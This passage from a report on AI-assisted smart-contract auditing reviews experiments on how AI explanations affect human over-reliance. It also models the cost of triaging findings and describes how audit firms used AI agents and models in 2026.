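One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a written argument against a written question, whereas nobody could work out from the facts in Marusich and colleagues' experiment whether a particular student had passed. *Show me the evidence* (2026) supports this interpretation. It tested fact-checking explanations that picked out passages of evidence and described how each affected the verdict, and found that they didn't lead people to rely on wrong advice more than they did with no explanation.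 The researchers warn, however, that a system could mislead people by choosing its evidence selectively.

Showing people arguments for each of two possible answers may also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), this didn't improve people's overall accuracy, but it did improve their accuracy when the model's first guess was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result is tentative, but it agrees with Palod and colleagues' result.

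These results favour smart-contract explanations that point to particular lines and include the best reason to doubt the finding. A developer can easily check that line 3 of `withdraw()` comes before line 5. The reason for doubt might be "This is a false alarm if a lock protects every function that uses these balances", which gives the developer something specific to look for. But developers who don't have the code for those functions, because it is in another contract, are in much the same position as the participants with the science problems.

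The experiment closest to a developer's work is in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026). In it, 34 people, about half of them working software developers, chose whether to accept or reject nine small changes to Python code. GPT-4o recommended a decision on every change, with no reasons for some, a list of reasons for others, and both a list of reasons and detailed notes on the relevant code for the rest.

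| What people saw | Trust, out of 5 | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.4 | 67% |
| With reasons | 3.8 | 89% |
| With reasons and detailed notes | 4.0 | 77% |

People trusted the most detailed version but followed it less often than the version that gave only reasons, though the difference in how often they followed it could be due to chance. The detailed notes gave them more to disagree with. One participant overruled the recommendation after noticing that the argument seemed to contradict it.

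But every recommendation matched what the project's maintainers decided, so the participant who overruled one was wrong by the study's standard. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations. The researchers propose a follow-up that pairs each level of explanation with both right and wrong recommendations.

None of these experiments used smart contracts, and nobody appears to have published a test in which auditors judge a mixture of real and false findings with and without explanations. It is therefore uncertain how much the results apply to auditors, who know more about their subject than most of the participants did and can run the code.

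### What it costs to review a batch of findings

Over-reliance also affects the cost of triage, the work of sorting real findings from false ones. Suppose a tool reports 50 findings, of which 10 are real. The reviewer's time costs $150 an hour, and each false finding they accept wastes four hours on a needless change and its tests. To keep the example simple, suppose the reviewer recognises every real flaw they look at. They could work in three ways:

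- **Read only the explanations.** This takes five minutes per finding, and the reviewer accepts half of the false ones, roughly the rate at which people accepted wrong answers in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.
- **Check every finding against the code.** This takes half an hour per finding, and the reviewer accepts one false finding in ten.
- **Check only findings with a passing test.** The tool tries to write a test that reproduces each flaw. Tests pass for nine real flaws and three false ones, so 75% of these findings are real, the same share as for SmartPoC's confirmed findings on recent contracts. The reviewer checks these 12 as carefully as in the second method.

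| Method | Review time | Time wasted on false findings | Total cost | Real flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 4.2 hours | 80 hours | $12,625 | 10 |
| Every finding against the code | 25 hours | 16 hours | $6,150 | 10 |
| Only findings with a passing test | 6 hours | 1.2 hours | $1,080 | 9 |

If the tool can't write tests, reading only the explanations is the quickest way to review the batch, but it costs twice as much as careful checking because the reviewer accepts 20 false findings. The third method is by far the cheapest, but it misses a real flaw. Checking the other 38 findings would cost another $5,070, which would be worth it for a contract that will hold millions of dollars, but perhaps not for an early draft.

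The share of findings that are real matters even more. Let *p* be that share, *t* the hours needed to check a finding, *b* the share of false findings that the reviewer accepts, *m* the hours wasted on each of those, and *w* the hourly cost. Then:

cost per real flaw = *w* × [*t* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *m*] / *p*

With the figures for the second method, the cost per real flaw changes as follows:

| Share of findings that are real | Cost per real flaw |
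|---|---|
| 4% | $3,315 |
| 20% | $615 |
| 50% | $210 |

Running a leading model adds little to this cost, often $20 to $50 per project according to Hu and colleagues, who developed Heimdallr. A total of $3,315 is still a reasonable price for finding a flaw that could empty a large contract. But a developer can't spend 25 hours reviewing findings after every change, so a tool with many false alarms is much less useful for everyday programming than for a final audit.

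The half hour per finding is the least certain figure. In the code-review experiment, people took only about two and a half minutes per change, but the changes were short, didn't depend on other files and had no consequences for the participants. Abdelaziz and colleagues asked survey respondents how long they take to verify a warning, but their paper doesn't report the answers. Auditors could get a better estimate by timing themselves on a sample of their own findings.

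### How practice changed in 2026

The share of model-written bug reports worth reading has risen sharply for ordinary software, according to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (July 2026), Josh Aas wrote that most such reports sent to open-source projects in 2025 were probably "slop", but that by 2026 there was "probably a real bug there worth looking at". He added that models still often misjudged how serious a flaw was or whether anyone could exploit it.

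This is one experienced person's impression, without counts, and it isn't about smart contracts. If it also holds for smart contracts, reviewers will spend less time rejecting nonsense and a larger share of their time deciding which real bugs matter. Aas now recommends using language models to audit all existing code and to review every change.

The audit firm Trail of Bits reports a similar shift. It says only 5% of its staff initially supported its move to AI, but a year later its auditors were finding 200 bugs a week with AI on what it calls "the right engagements". That figure comes from favourable projects, so it doesn't represent an average week.

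The firm also uses agents to prepare for audits. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes the firm's review of Miden, a system that runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs that they ran correctly. Part of Miden's code is in a new low-level language that had almost no developer tools. Over six months, the firm's agents built software for navigating the code, a static analyser, and a decompiler that translates the code into a more readable form.

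To guard against the agents' mistakes, the auditors limited the decompiler to code that it could translate correctly, used one company's model to write the decompiler and another's to review it, and had agents compare random samples of its output with the original. Any mistake found became a permanent test. The new tools helped uncover a missing check, a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds.

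The agents also modelled Miden in Lean and produced 95 proofs that parts of its core library were correct. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, so the proof doesn't have to convince a reader. People still have to check that the model matches the real system and that each proof establishes the right property. This use of tools is a large change from 2023, when most auditors surveyed by Chaliasos and colleagues spent no more than a fifth of an audit using them.

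Other firms report faster discoveries. zkSecurity, which audits cryptographic software, used an AI-assisted system to find flaws in several projects, including Cloudflare's cryptography library. It says auditing these projects would otherwise have taken a long time. The firm also describes two attacks in 2026 on systems whose developers hadn't properly completed the cryptographic set-up. Audits often leave out that step, but zkSecurity says a very simple prompt detects the mistake immediately.

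In another case, developers acted quickly on an AI-generated finding. Axiom reports that its AI auditor found a critical flaw in Starknet, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. A code change in June 2026 introduced the flaw after zkSecurity had audited the system, and despite mathematical proofs covering some of its components. On 5 June, Axiom sent StarkWare, which develops Starknet, a report of the flaw and a working demonstration of it. StarkWare released a fix soon afterwards.

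The demonstration probably helped, since StarkWare could reproduce the problem without relying on the AI's explanation. But Axiom, zkSecurity and Trail of Bits all have a commercial interest in making their methods look good, and they are more likely to publicise a successful finding than one a developer rejected.
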